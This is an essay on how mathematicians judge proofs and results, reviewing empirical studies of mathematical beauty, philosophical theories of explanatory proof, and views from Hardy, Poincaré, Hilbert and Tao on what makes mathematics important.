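In 1988 David Wells, a writer on mathematics, invited readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. He received 76 replies and counted 68 of them (Wells 1990). The highest-scoring theorems included the infinitude of the primes, Euler's identity (e^(iπ) = −1) and Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. In that formula, the number of corners plus the number of faces is always two more than the number of edges. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 6 faces and 12 edges.

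Wells's respondents ranked an identity of Srinivasa Ramanujan's last. It concerns partitions, which are ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. There are 5 partitions of 4, 30 of 9 and 135 of 14, and the identity shows that the count is a multiple of 5 for every number that ends in 4 or 9. Hardy, who had worked with Ramanujan, wrote that he would choose this formula if he had to select one from all of Ramanujan's work. Many of the respondents may not have known what the formula was for.

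Their comments also conflicted. Some marked a theorem down because it had no simple proof, while others marked theorems down for being too simple. Wells sympathised with Tito Tonietti's remark that beauty depends on historical and cultural context and so tends to be hard to quantify.

In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) studied what mathematicians are praising when they call something beautiful, which a poll of theorems can't show. They asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and found four largely independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

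They also calculated how closely each adjective correlated with "beautiful". A correlation of 1 would mean that the proofs ranked in the same order on both words, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| ingenious | 0.60 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

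The figure for "simple" contradicts a long tradition that equates beauty with simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so mathematicians think of them first when asked for a beautiful example. Rota's view fits the data better, but only in part. He thought that elegance was a matter of presentation and had little to do with beauty, but "elegant" correlated with "beautiful" more strongly than any other word did. He also thought that beauty doesn't come in degrees, but 73 per cent of the participants chose one of the three middle ratings for "beautiful". The low figure for "explanatory" counts against identifying beauty with understanding. Even the figure for "enlightening" may be inflated, because people who like a proof tend to rate it highly on every positive word.

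Each participant rated a different proof, so the study couldn't show whether any two of them would have agreed. For the follow-up, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate Kelly's proof on 20 adjectives. They expected it to do well, given where they had found it, but 60.4 per cent of participants rated it below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale and 31.5 per cent rated it above. The participants fell into three groups. The largest, with 51 people, rated the proof highly for aesthetics, precision and utility. A group of 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the other 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither participants' career stage nor whether they worked in pure or applied mathematics predicted their ratings.

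However, the aesthetic scale consisted of the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", and did not include "beautiful". Someone could find Kelly's proof beautiful but too short to be profound. This may explain some of the low scores, but it doesn't so easily explain their wide spread.

Reputation may also influence mathematicians' judgments. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, repeated the experiment with 203 mathematicians and told half of them that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who were not. The information made no such difference to applied mathematicians, who are probably less familiar with the book.

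### Choosing between pairs

Two people can agree that one proof is more beautiful than another but score the proofs differently because one person marks more generously. Asking people which of two proofs is more beautiful avoids this problem. Sa, in a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, concludes that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful, but seem to disagree about what makes them so.

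In the experiments on equations, 24 mathematicians in Britain, 24 in China and 81 British undergraduates each chose the more beautiful equation from each of 20 pairs. All three groups ranked Euler's identity first. The British mathematicians' scores for the equations correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' scores and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. Shorter equations tended to do better, which suggests that simplicity matters, at least for equations. Another 31 mathematicians compared eight proofs, and Euclid's proof about primes came top.

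This is much more agreement than the ratings of Kelly's proof suggested, but it is agreement between groups, not individuals. Suppose that 60 per cent of mathematicians prefer one equation to another. Any two large groups will then almost certainly rank the equations in the same order, but two mathematicians chosen at random will disagree 48 per cent of the time. High correlations between groups therefore show a shared tendency, but individuals may still often disagree. Euler's identity and Euclid's proof may also have won partly because they are famous examples of mathematical beauty.

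Familiarity seems to affect how beautiful people find an equation. Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues (2021) asked 20 mathematics undergraduates and 20 other students to sort 64 equations into nine piles, from least to most aesthetic. Both groups preferred equations they already knew. The mathematics students agreed with one another more than the other students did.

Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art* describes a 2019 study in which the psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger gave four short mathematical arguments to Americans with no special training. One was the trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. One group judged how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings, and another did the same with pieces of piano music. A third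 group rated the arguments and the paintings on nine qualities, such as elegance and intricacy. TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how people gauge the beauty of math* reports that there were 300 participants and that they agreed more often than chance would predict.

The third group's ratings also predicted how the first group had matched arguments with paintings. Inglis, whose own work had led him to expect unstable judgments, told Scientific American that he found the results counterintuitive but very persuasive. But agreement can be better than chance and still be weak. People may also match an intricate argument with an intricate painting without finding either beautiful.

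### Formulae in a brain scanner

In a 2014 study by the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and colleagues, including the mathematician Michael Atiyah, fifteen mathematicians rated 60 formulae for beauty on a scale from −5 to 5. Two or three weeks later, they classified each formula as ugly, neutral or beautiful while in a brain scanner. Afterwards they rated how well they understood each one.

When the mathematicians found a formula more beautiful, there was more activity in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain behind the eyes. Earlier experiments had found activity in the same region when people enjoyed music or paintings. The mathematicians tended to find a formula more beautiful if they understood it, but the link between beauty and brain activity remained after the researchers controlled for understanding.

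Some philosophers, such as Cain Todd, suspect that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful are praising its contribution to knowledge rather than making an aesthetic judgment. The scans are weak evidence against this, because they suggest that mathematicians feel a pleasure similar to that of art. But the same brain region responds to food and money, so the activity may show only that the mathematicians liked the formulas. It cannot show whether they were responding to a property of the formula or to their own success in understanding it.

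The study also measured how far mathematicians agree with themselves. The correlation between their first and second ratings was about 0.61, and ratings of some formulae changed a lot. If a mathematician's own ratings can change within three weeks, some of the disagreement between mathematicians may be only this kind of drift.

### Property, understanding or ease

Explanations of these judgments fall into three groups. Objectivists, such as Hardy, think that beauty is a property of the proof and that a good judge detects it. More recent objectivists specify the property. According to *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty* (Blåsjö, 2018), Lange holds that a proof is beautiful if it exploits the most striking feature of the theorem, such as a symmetry. Ulianov Montaño thinks Georg Cantor's proof that no infinite list includes every real number is elegant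 because it has few steps.

Cognitive accounts, such as Rota's, identify beauty with the experience of understanding. Blåsjö, in *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History*, defines a beautiful proof as one "which the mind can play its way through with a natural grace". The reader grasps the proof as a whole and sees what every detail is for. An ugly proof makes the reader check one step at a time, without any sense of where the argument is going. The mathematician Alan Cain compares the ugly steps to a god lowered by crane at the end of a Greek play to resolve the plot.

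Blåsjö argues that a cognitive account explains both beauty and ugliness, whereas objectivists tend to use a separate theory for each. He also asks why symmetry or brevity should please anyone, if not because of how human minds work. He points out that in the adjective study, "ingenious", "inspired" and "enlightening" were much closer to "beautiful" than "efficient", "minimal" or "simple" were. However, "ingenious" describes the proof at least as naturally as it describes the reader's experience, so an objectivist could also cite this evidence. Blåsjö further charges that philosophers prefer objective accounts because they want mathematics to look rational, but even if they do, that doesn't show their arguments are wrong.

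Fluency accounts make a less flattering claim. They hold that what people experience as beauty is ease, whether or not they have understood anything.

### How ease can feel like beauty or truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a mind takes something in. Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2004 that people find an object more beautiful the more fluently they can process it. This ease comes partly from the object, because symmetry, repetition and sharp contrast make things easier to perceive, and partly from the person, because anything they have seen before is easier to take in.

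The ease is mildly pleasant, but people usually can't tell where the feeling comes from. They attribute it to whatever they are judging, so the same feeling makes a picture seem more attractive or a statement seem more likely to be true. Reber and Schwarz showed the effect on truth in 1999 with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". People were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour stood out clearly from the background.

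Ease alone can't make a fact beautiful, since 2 + 2 = 4 is easy but isn't among the most beautiful facts in mathematics. Defenders of the theory reply that people notice fluency mainly when it is greater than they expected. A proof would then be beautiful if it suddenly made something easy that had seemed hard. This fits Kelly's proof, and would explain why mathematicians remember insight as a light bulb turning on. It would also explain why the adjective study found no link between beauty and simplicity, because a proof that was simple from the start would not be easier than expected.

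Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The Use of Heuristics in Intuitive Mathematical Judgment*, tested whether symmetry makes a calculation seem correct. They showed people sums with dot patterns in place of numerals, some symmetrical and some not, and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. People accepted more sums, both correct and incorrect, when the patterns were symmetrical. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, they would have accepted more of the correct sums and rejected more of the incorrect ones. They seem to have used symmetry as a sign of correctness, although it did not indicate correctness in this experiment.

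The same habit may often work outside the laboratory. People meet more true statements than false ones on many subjects, so a familiar statement is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. This is especially true for mathematicians, who spend years reading theorems that are nearly all correct. Symmetry can also be a clue. The area of a triangle depends on the lengths of its sides but not on the order in which anyone lists them, so a formula that gives a different answer when two sides change places must be wrong.

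Ease of understanding misleads us when it comes from something unrelated to truth, or when a pattern is easy to see but doesn't continue. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. Nearly everyone expects 32 next, but the maximum for six points is 31.

The feeling of insight can mislead in the same way. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge claims in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Claims seemed truer to people who had a moment of insight while unscrambling the word, although solving an anagram gives no evidence that the claim is true. If Rota is right that mathematicians call a proof beautiful because it enlightens them, they have some reason to check whether they understand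 the proof or only feel that they do.

### Telling the explanations apart

Choosing between these accounts is hard because a good proof tends to have a neat structure, help the reader understand the result and become easy to follow. An experiment to decide between the accounts would have to separate these features.

One way to test these accounts is to change how a proof looks without changing its argument. On fluency accounts, clearer print should make the proof seem more beautiful. On cognitive accounts, it should do so only if it helps the reader understand the proof. Objectivists would treat any effect as a mistake by the judge. The experiment with dots comes closest to this test, but it measured judgments of correctness, and a quick decision about dots is very different from a mathematician's considered judgment of a proof.

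Another way to test a cognitive account is to look for beauty without understanding. Zeki and his colleagues also tested 12 people who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16. They understood almost none of the formulae but still found a few beautiful. This is awkward for a cognitive account, unless they were admiring the marks on the page, as people admire calligraphy in a language they can't read. The opposite case, understanding without beauty, is more common. A reader can follow every step of the proof about reversed numbers and still find it tiresome. A defender of the cognitive account can reply that following the steps is different from grasping the whole, but then needs a way to measure that grasp without asking whether the proof was beautiful.

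Researchers could also follow readers over time. If beauty comes from understanding, a proof should seem more beautiful once the reader sees the main idea, and further reading should add little. If it comes from fluency, repeated reading should make the proof seem more beautiful even when the reader learns nothing new. None of the studies above tested this. The link that Zeki's team found between understanding and beauty doesn't show which comes first, because mathematicians may have spent longer on formulae they already liked.

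An objectivist would expect the agreement between British and Chinese mathematicians, but so would someone who holds a cognitive account, since the two groups have the same kind of mind and much of the same training. The two accounts would differ only about a reader with very different abilities. Someone who could hold millions of positions in memory might survey the draughts proof as easily as other people survey Euclid's. On a cognitive account the proof could be beautiful to that reader, but an objectivist who thinks a long list of cases is ugly would have to say the reader was wrong to find it beautiful.

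### Does disagreement count against objectivism?

In a study by Inglis and Aberdein, 112 mathematicians read the same short proof and agreed about its beauty less than they should have if beauty were a property that experts could detect. Inglis and Aberdein took this as some support for the view that beauty is subjective, though they distinguished agreement from objectivity. Their results are still a problem for philosophers who present a single proof as beautiful or explanatory and assume that every mathematician would agree.

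An objectivist can reply that different experts notice different features of a proof. Aigner and Ziegler admired an argument that uses distance to solve a problem that doesn't mention it. Coxeter objected to the same step because the problem doesn't mention distance. Both sides understood the proof, and each was right about the feature it noticed.

This reply needs independent support, since otherwise it could explain away any disagreement. If training determines what mathematicians notice, their field should predict their ratings. It didn't, but this is weak evidence because fewer than 20 of the 112 participants worked outside pure mathematics. A more informative test would be to point out the same features to everyone and see whether their ratings moved closer together.

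Sa found that people mostly agreed about which objects were beautiful but disagreed about the criteria. This fits poorly with the reply that experts reach different verdicts because they apply different criteria, since they should then disagree about both. Perhaps people respond to something in common but are poor at explaining what it is. Inglis and Aberdein mention an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People failed to notice about three-quarters of these swaps, and they often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Hardy's and Rota's accounts of their own taste may be unreliable for the same reason.

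Even if the reply succeeds, it establishes facts only about the parts of a proof. One such fact is that Kelly's proof uses distance, which the theorem doesn't mention. Whether this makes the proof more or less beautiful depends on how much a reader values surprise compared with using only what the problem requires, and studying the proof further wouldn't settle that.

The evidence best fits the view that beauty depends on both the proof and the reader. Some proofs suit human minds better than others, and training changes which proofs suit a particular mind. On this view, a mathematician who calls a proof beautiful can be mistaken, for instance if other trained readers find it tedious once they have understood it. But a reader with different abilities or priorities could dislike Euclid's proof without being mistaken.

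## What makes a proof explain its theorem?

Mathematicians also praise proofs for explaining why a theorem holds, which sounds less like a report of pleasure than calling a proof beautiful does. In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Lange (2016) traces the distinction between proofs that explain a theorem and proofs that only establish it to ancient Greek mathematicians. He also quotes a complaint from a French logic textbook of 1662 that proofs by contradiction force readers to agree without showing them the reason. By that standard, the proof about primes that Hardy admired does not explain its theorem, because it is a proof by contradiction.

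### Proving one formula twice

The sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2. For n = 100, it is 5,050.

One way to prove this is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number k it also holds for k + 1. The formula holds for 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2, then adding the next number gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

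which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. So the formula holds for 2, therefore for 3, and so on for ever.

Another proof writes the sum S twice, once forwards and once backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n  
S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. So 2S = n(n + 1), and halving this gives the formula.

According to Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, philosophers generally consider the doubling proof more explanatory than the induction proof. The doubling proof produces the formula, whereas induction can only confirm a formula that someone has already guessed. A reader of the doubling proof can also see where each part of the formula comes from. The n is the number of columns, the n + 1 is the sum of each column, and the 2 is there because the list appears twice.

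But the philosopher James Robert Brown, whom Wilhelm quotes, thought that induction probably explains this formula better than a picture does. One could defend induction by arguing that the whole numbers are what you get by starting from a first number and repeatedly adding 1, so a proof that follows those steps relies on what the whole numbers fundamentally are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* summarises Lange's argument against this. One could prove the formula for 5 instead of 1, then work both upwards and downwards from there. If ordinary induction explains, this version should too. But then the formula's truth for 1 would help explain its truth for 5, and its truth for 5 would help explain its truth for 1, and explanations are not supposed to be circular. Alan Baker replied that the two kinds of induction need not be equally explanatory.

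### Theories of explanatory proof

Mark Steiner started the modern debate in 1978. He thought an explanatory proof relies on a characterising property, which distinguishes an object from others in the same family. The reader must be able to see that the theorem depends on this property, and how the theorem would change for a different object.

*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes his example, a proof that no fraction a/b equals the square root of 2. If one did, a² would equal 2b². Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number in 2b², which is impossible if the two are equal. The same argument works for the square root of 3 but fails for the square root of 4, which does equal a fraction, 2/1.

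The doubling proof passes Steiner's test. It works because the numbers go up in equal steps, so from one column to the next, the top row rises by as much as the bottom row falls. For 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, every column adds up to 22, so the total is 5 × 22/2 = 55. For the squares 1, 4 and 9, the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, so the proof fails. Steiner thought that inductive proofs usually can't be varied like this, because one needs the new formula before starting the induction.

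Lange offers a counterexample. The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6. An inductive proof starts with 1 × 2 × 3 and shows that each later product differs from the one before by a multiple of 6. For example, going from 4 × 5 × 6 to 5 × 6 × 7 adds 3 × 5 × 6. The proof adapts easily to four consecutive numbers and multiples of 24, so it should count as explanatory, but Lange thinks it isn't. A better proof uses the fact that among any three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

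Philip Kitcher thought that to explain is to unify. In his view, the best way to organise a body of knowledge derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, provided the patterns are not so loose that anything fits them. A proof explains its theorem if it follows one of these patterns. The doubling proof plausibly does, since its pattern covers every list that goes up in equal steps. But induction proves theorems throughout mathematics, so its pattern is at least as likely to be included. Kitcher's theory therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the doubling proof, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not design it to compare individual proofs.

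The usual counterexamples to Kitcher's account are methods that prove many theorems without explaining much. For example, one can prove many theorems of geometry by describing the figure with coordinates and working through the algebra. This unifies geometry very well by Kitcher's criteria, but the calculation often doesn't show which feature of the figure is responsible for the result.

In Lange's own theory, people ask for an explanation when some feature of the theorem strikes them, such as its symmetry, its simplicity or the fact that it covers many cases. A proof explains the theorem if it exploits a feature of the same kind in the problem.

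One of his examples uses the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator. Take the three digits in any row, column or diagonal, and write them forwards and then backwards, as in 123321. All sixteen numbers of this kind are multiples of 37. Checking them one at a time proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. However, the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d, and the six-digit number is

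1221 × (91a + 10d).

Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, every such number is a multiple of 37. The result was striking because it held for all sixteen numbers, and this proof derives it from a property they all share.

A problem about coins shows how symmetry can play the same role. Someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 turns out to be equally likely. A page of calculus proves this, but the answer appears only after the terms cancel. We can instead decide each flip by picking another random number between 0 and 1 and calling the flip heads if that number is less than p. The number of heads is then the number of picks below p. Since p and the 2,000 picks are all chosen in the same way, p is equally likely to come anywhere when they are put in order of size, so every number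 of heads is equally likely.

On Lange's account, the doubling proof explains the sum formula because it treats every n alike. Induction comes close, but it handles n = 1 separately, so Lange places it between an explanation and a proof with no explanatory power. Another proof pairs numbers from opposite ends of the list, but it needs a separate calculation when n is odd, because the middle number has no partner. Both calculations give n(n + 1)/2, and this proof makes their agreement look like a coincidence. The doubling proof shows that it isn't one, because the numbers are symmetric around (n + 1)/2 whether or not (n + 1)/2 is one of them.

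Theorems without any striking feature are a problem for this theory. Lange has claimed that it makes no sense to ask why the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4, except as a way of asking for a proof. But when Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked mathematicians which of several proofs best explained an equally unremarkable fact about an equation, the mathematicians answered without apparent difficulty and largely agreed.

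### Explaining to whom?

Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself. They thought calling a proof explanatory means only that some audience wants that kind of proof. Lange answers that people can want a proof without finding it explanatory. Someone might want to see all sixteen calculator numbers checked, and then be even more curious about why 37 divides them all.

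Other philosophers accept that explanation depends on the reader, but on the reader's understanding rather than the reader's wishes. D'Alessandro and Lehet argue in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics* that a piece of mathematics explains if it produces the right kind of understanding. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos had earlier proposed that explanatory proofs tend to direct attention to the important step, fit new information into what the reader knows, and avoid overloading memory. Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* similarly argues that the proofs Lange favours are simply easier to grasp. This would account for the appeal of the doubling proof, which a reader can take in at a glance.

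In Lange's theory, whether a proof explains its theorem depends partly on which features of the theorem the reader notices. He accepts that extraterrestrials who noticed different features ought to count different proofs as explanatory. But he thinks that once a feature has caught someone's attention, they don't get to decide which proofs account for it.

### Comparing nine proofs

Mejía Ramos, Evans and their colleagues tested how far mathematicians agree about which arguments explain a claim better. They chose nine arguments for the claim that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Sixteen mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each saw 20 random pairs of these arguments and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the claim holds. The researchers asked them not to consider how a particular audience might receive the arguments.

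The researchers converted the 760 choices into scores. An argument that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of the time.

| Argument | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factorises the equation | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
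| Contrapositive | Shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Rewrites the function using calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Approximates the solutions by computer | −2.70 |

The scores from the two universities correlated at 0.91. When the researchers repeatedly split all the participants into two random halves, the scores from the halves correlated at 0.95 on average. As with the experiments on beautiful equations, scores from different groups can correlate strongly even when individuals disagree. The scores imply that participants would choose the elementary argument over the one-line argument 57 per cent of the time, which is nearly an even split. But they would choose the proof by contradiction over the visual one 94 per cent of the time,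 so individuals must mostly agree about that pair. This result also counts against the old complaint about proofs by contradiction, though a single example can't refute it.

The agreement may be unusually high because the arguments were so different and the algebra was so easy. Experts might disagree more about research-level proofs, where their backgrounds matter. The study didn't include a proof by induction, so it doesn't settle the dispute about the sum formula.

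The elementary and two-column arguments are mathematically the same but received very different scores, which is more awkward for objectivists. The scores imply that about 85 per cent of choices between them would favour the elementary version. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the two-column version's extra detail got in the way of expert readers. If so, the participants were judging how easily they could understand the argument, despite their instructions.

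### How often mathematicians mention explanation

Steiner claimed that mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate, but Resnik and Kushner claimed that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining anything. In *Using corpus linguistics to investigate mathematical explanation*, Mejía-Ramos, Alcock and colleagues counted "explain" and related words in 5,087 mathematics papers and 11,787 physics papers posted online in early 2009.

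The words appeared 159 times per million in mathematics and 363 times per million in physics, compared with about 250 in everyday English. About 37 per cent of the mathematics papers used at least one of them, but words such as "prove" and "proof" were nearly 23 times as common. Mathematicians also wrote about explaining "how" almost twice as often as explaining "why", while physicists wrote about explaining "why" more often. Papers from the following four months showed the same pattern.

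So explicit talk of explanation is neither routine nor rare in mathematics papers. Mathematicians may discuss it more freely elsewhere. *Explanation in mathematical conversations*, a study of online forums, found that explanation was widespread and not limited to proofs. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on proofs. In 1770, for instance, Joseph-Louis Lagrange explained why several tricks for solving cubic and quartic equations worked by showing that they all used the same underlying method.

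### Thurston and the four-colour theorem

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist and Fields Medalist William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He had learned this partly from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of powerful results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. He came to think that he had given them theorems when they also wanted ways of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his methods so that others could build on them.

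Thurston applied this view to the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that if a map containing any of these arrangements needed five colours, so would some smaller map. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five colours.

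Some mathematicians objected to a proof that no person could check by hand. Thurston thought the controversy reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether the proof was correct. Later events support him. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a proof with only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Coq accepted. These removed any serious doubt about the theorem, but many mathematicians still feel they don't know why it holds. Long AI proofs that nobody yet understands provoke the same complaint.

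The overall strategy of the proof is easy to follow, but the proof gives no reason why all 633 arrangements should pass the computer's test. Similarly, checking the calculator numbers one by one doesn't explain why they are all multiples of 37. There turned out to be a reason for the calculator numbers, but there may not be one for the four-colour theorem.

### Is explanation more objective than beauty?

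Lange suspects that explanatory proofs are always beautiful, or at least not ugly, because the features that make them explanatory also make them attractive. If he were right, judgments of beauty might gain some objectivity from their link to explanation. But Inglis and Aberdein's study of the adjectives mathematicians apply to proofs found only a weak link between "explanatory" and "beautiful", so mathematicians seem to use the two words to judge different things.

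The experiments don't show that mathematicians agree more about explanation than about beauty. Mathematicians disagreed widely about Kelly's proof, but they rated it in isolation. In Sa's paired comparisons of equations, British and Chinese mathematicians agreed about beauty almost as closely as the Auckland and Rutgers groups agreed about explanation.

The better argument for objectivity is that a request for explanation can be specific enough to have a right answer. Suppose someone asks why the same formula gives the sum for both odd and even n. The doubling proof answers this and separate calculations for the two cases do not, as anyone can confirm by reading them. It is much harder to find a question about beauty that a proof could answer this way. The case for objectivity is therefore stronger for explanatory value than for beauty, but explanatory value is objective only relative to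 a question. People need not ask why odd and even numbers share a formula, but anyone who does would be wrong to accept two unrelated calculations as the answer.

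## How do mathematicians decide which results matter?

A proof can fully explain why all sixteen calculator numbers are multiples of 37, but the fact still matters very little. Mathematicians need to judge which facts matter because they have to decide what to work on, what to publish and whom to hire, usually before anyone can see what a result will lead to. A few famous mathematicians have written down what they look for.

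### Hardy, Poincaré and Hilbert

Hardy judged a theorem by whether its ideas were significant. Working out how White can force checkmate in three moves is genuine mathematics, and the solution may be ingenious, but he considered it trivial because its ideas lead to nothing outside chess. He expected serious theorems to influence later work, but he didn't think influence was what made them serious. Shakespeare, he pointed out, had an enormous effect on the English language, but that isn't why he was a great poet. Hardy didn't care about practical use either, and he took pride in the uselessness of number theory. As The New York Review of Books points out, number theory later became the basis of the encryption that protects credit card details online, but by Hardy's standard this didn't make it any more serious.

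In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré wrote that there are far too many facts to study. He thought the ones worth choosing reveal an unsuspected kinship between other facts, long known but wrongly believed to be unrelated. One of his own discoveries is a good example. He had been studying Fuchsian functions, which repeat their values under certain transformations, much as a wave repeats when shifted by one wavelength. As he stepped on to a bus, he realised that these were the same transformations that move shapes without distorting them in non-Euclidean geometry, where the parallel postulate fails. He could then use the geometry to study the functions.

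In a lecture in Paris in 1900, David Hilbert described what makes a good problem, rather than a good result. He wanted problems that are easy to state, hard enough to be attractive but not so hard that they defeat every effort, and likely to guide people towards further truths. One of his examples was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Hilbert admitted that it looked unimportant, but he credited it with leading Kummer to his ideal factors. Historians have since argued that Kummer was mainly trying to generalise quadratic reciprocity. Gauss had told a friend in 1816 that the theorem held little interest for him, because he could easily write down many similar claims that nobody could prove or refute.

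Gauss judged Fermat's problem by its statement, while Hilbert looked at what people had discovered by working on it. Hilbert could do that because Kummer's work on the problem was already half a century old, but he had to guess what would come from work on the 23 unsolved problems he published with his lecture.

### Tao's list

In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao gave an open-ended list of 21 ways in which mathematics can be good, including solving an important problem, inventing a technique, building a theory, explaining a subject clearly and choosing good research goals. He saw no obvious way to rank mathematics on a single scale, and no general agreement about how much each quality should count. The disagreement is partly tactical, because a new field may need bold conjectures more than polished theories, and partly cultural, because a field tends to attract people who already like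 its approach. He also warned against pursuing one quality at the expense of the rest, as when mathematicians in a field keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of classical theorems but never prove anything new.

Tao's main example was the history of Szemerédi's theorem. Van der Waerden's proof of his earlier theorem was elegant, but it gave absurdly large estimates of how many numbers are needed to guarantee a progression. Erdős and Turán made their conjecture partly to get better estimates. Szemerédi's intricate proof introduced powerful new tools, but it didn't improve the estimates because it relied on van der Waerden's theorem. Furstenberg then found a completely different proof by connecting the problem with ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. His method led to further theorems, some of which still had no elementary proof when Tao wrote.

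Each of these contributions was good in some ways and poor in others, and each led to work that was good in new ways. Tao tentatively suggested that there may be a universal notion of good mathematics, and that the qualities on his list are different routes to it. In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, he spoke more boldly of "some platonic good mathematics out there". He said that people who value beauty and people who value applications eventually reach the same mathematics if the subject is healthy.

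The proviso makes the claim hard to test. If we call a field unhealthy whenever its members' values fail to converge, no evidence could count against convergence. Tao also chose Szemerédi's theorem knowing that it was a success story, and he had contributed to that success himself. A fairer test would start with results that mathematicians admired for one quality in, say, 1950, and count how many turned out to have others.

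### How a result gains its standing

No central body hands out problems to mathematicians, so any agreement about which results matter has to come from many smaller decisions. Tao told Quanta Magazine that as a student he imagined there was one, a council of greybeards.

In an earlier essay on automation and mathematical research, Venkatesh drew attention to how mathematicians decide which results matter. Peter Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* quotes the essay's opening, which imagines a machine called Alephzero that teaches itself high school and college mathematics, then works through the exercises in a series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians everywhere start running copies of it. Venkatesh asked what would happen over the following decade. According to Rodrigo Ochigame's abstract for a talk that discussed the essay, Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge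 and partial automation in mathematics*, Venkatesh examined how mathematicians now negotiate the value of results and reach consensus.

Some of the negotiation is public. Hilbert's list made its problems famous, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. But a place on a list doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the solution. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that websites such as the Erdős problems database already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check.

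Referees and editors judge interest as well as correctness. Andrew Granville, a number theorist who edited the journal *Mathematics of Computation* for many years, found the job mostly boring because so many authors sent in calculations with no clear purpose. He wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022) that they seemed to hope the results would help someone more serious. Citations show whether others have found a use for a paper, but a paper in a crowded field gets more of them than an equally good one in a small field.

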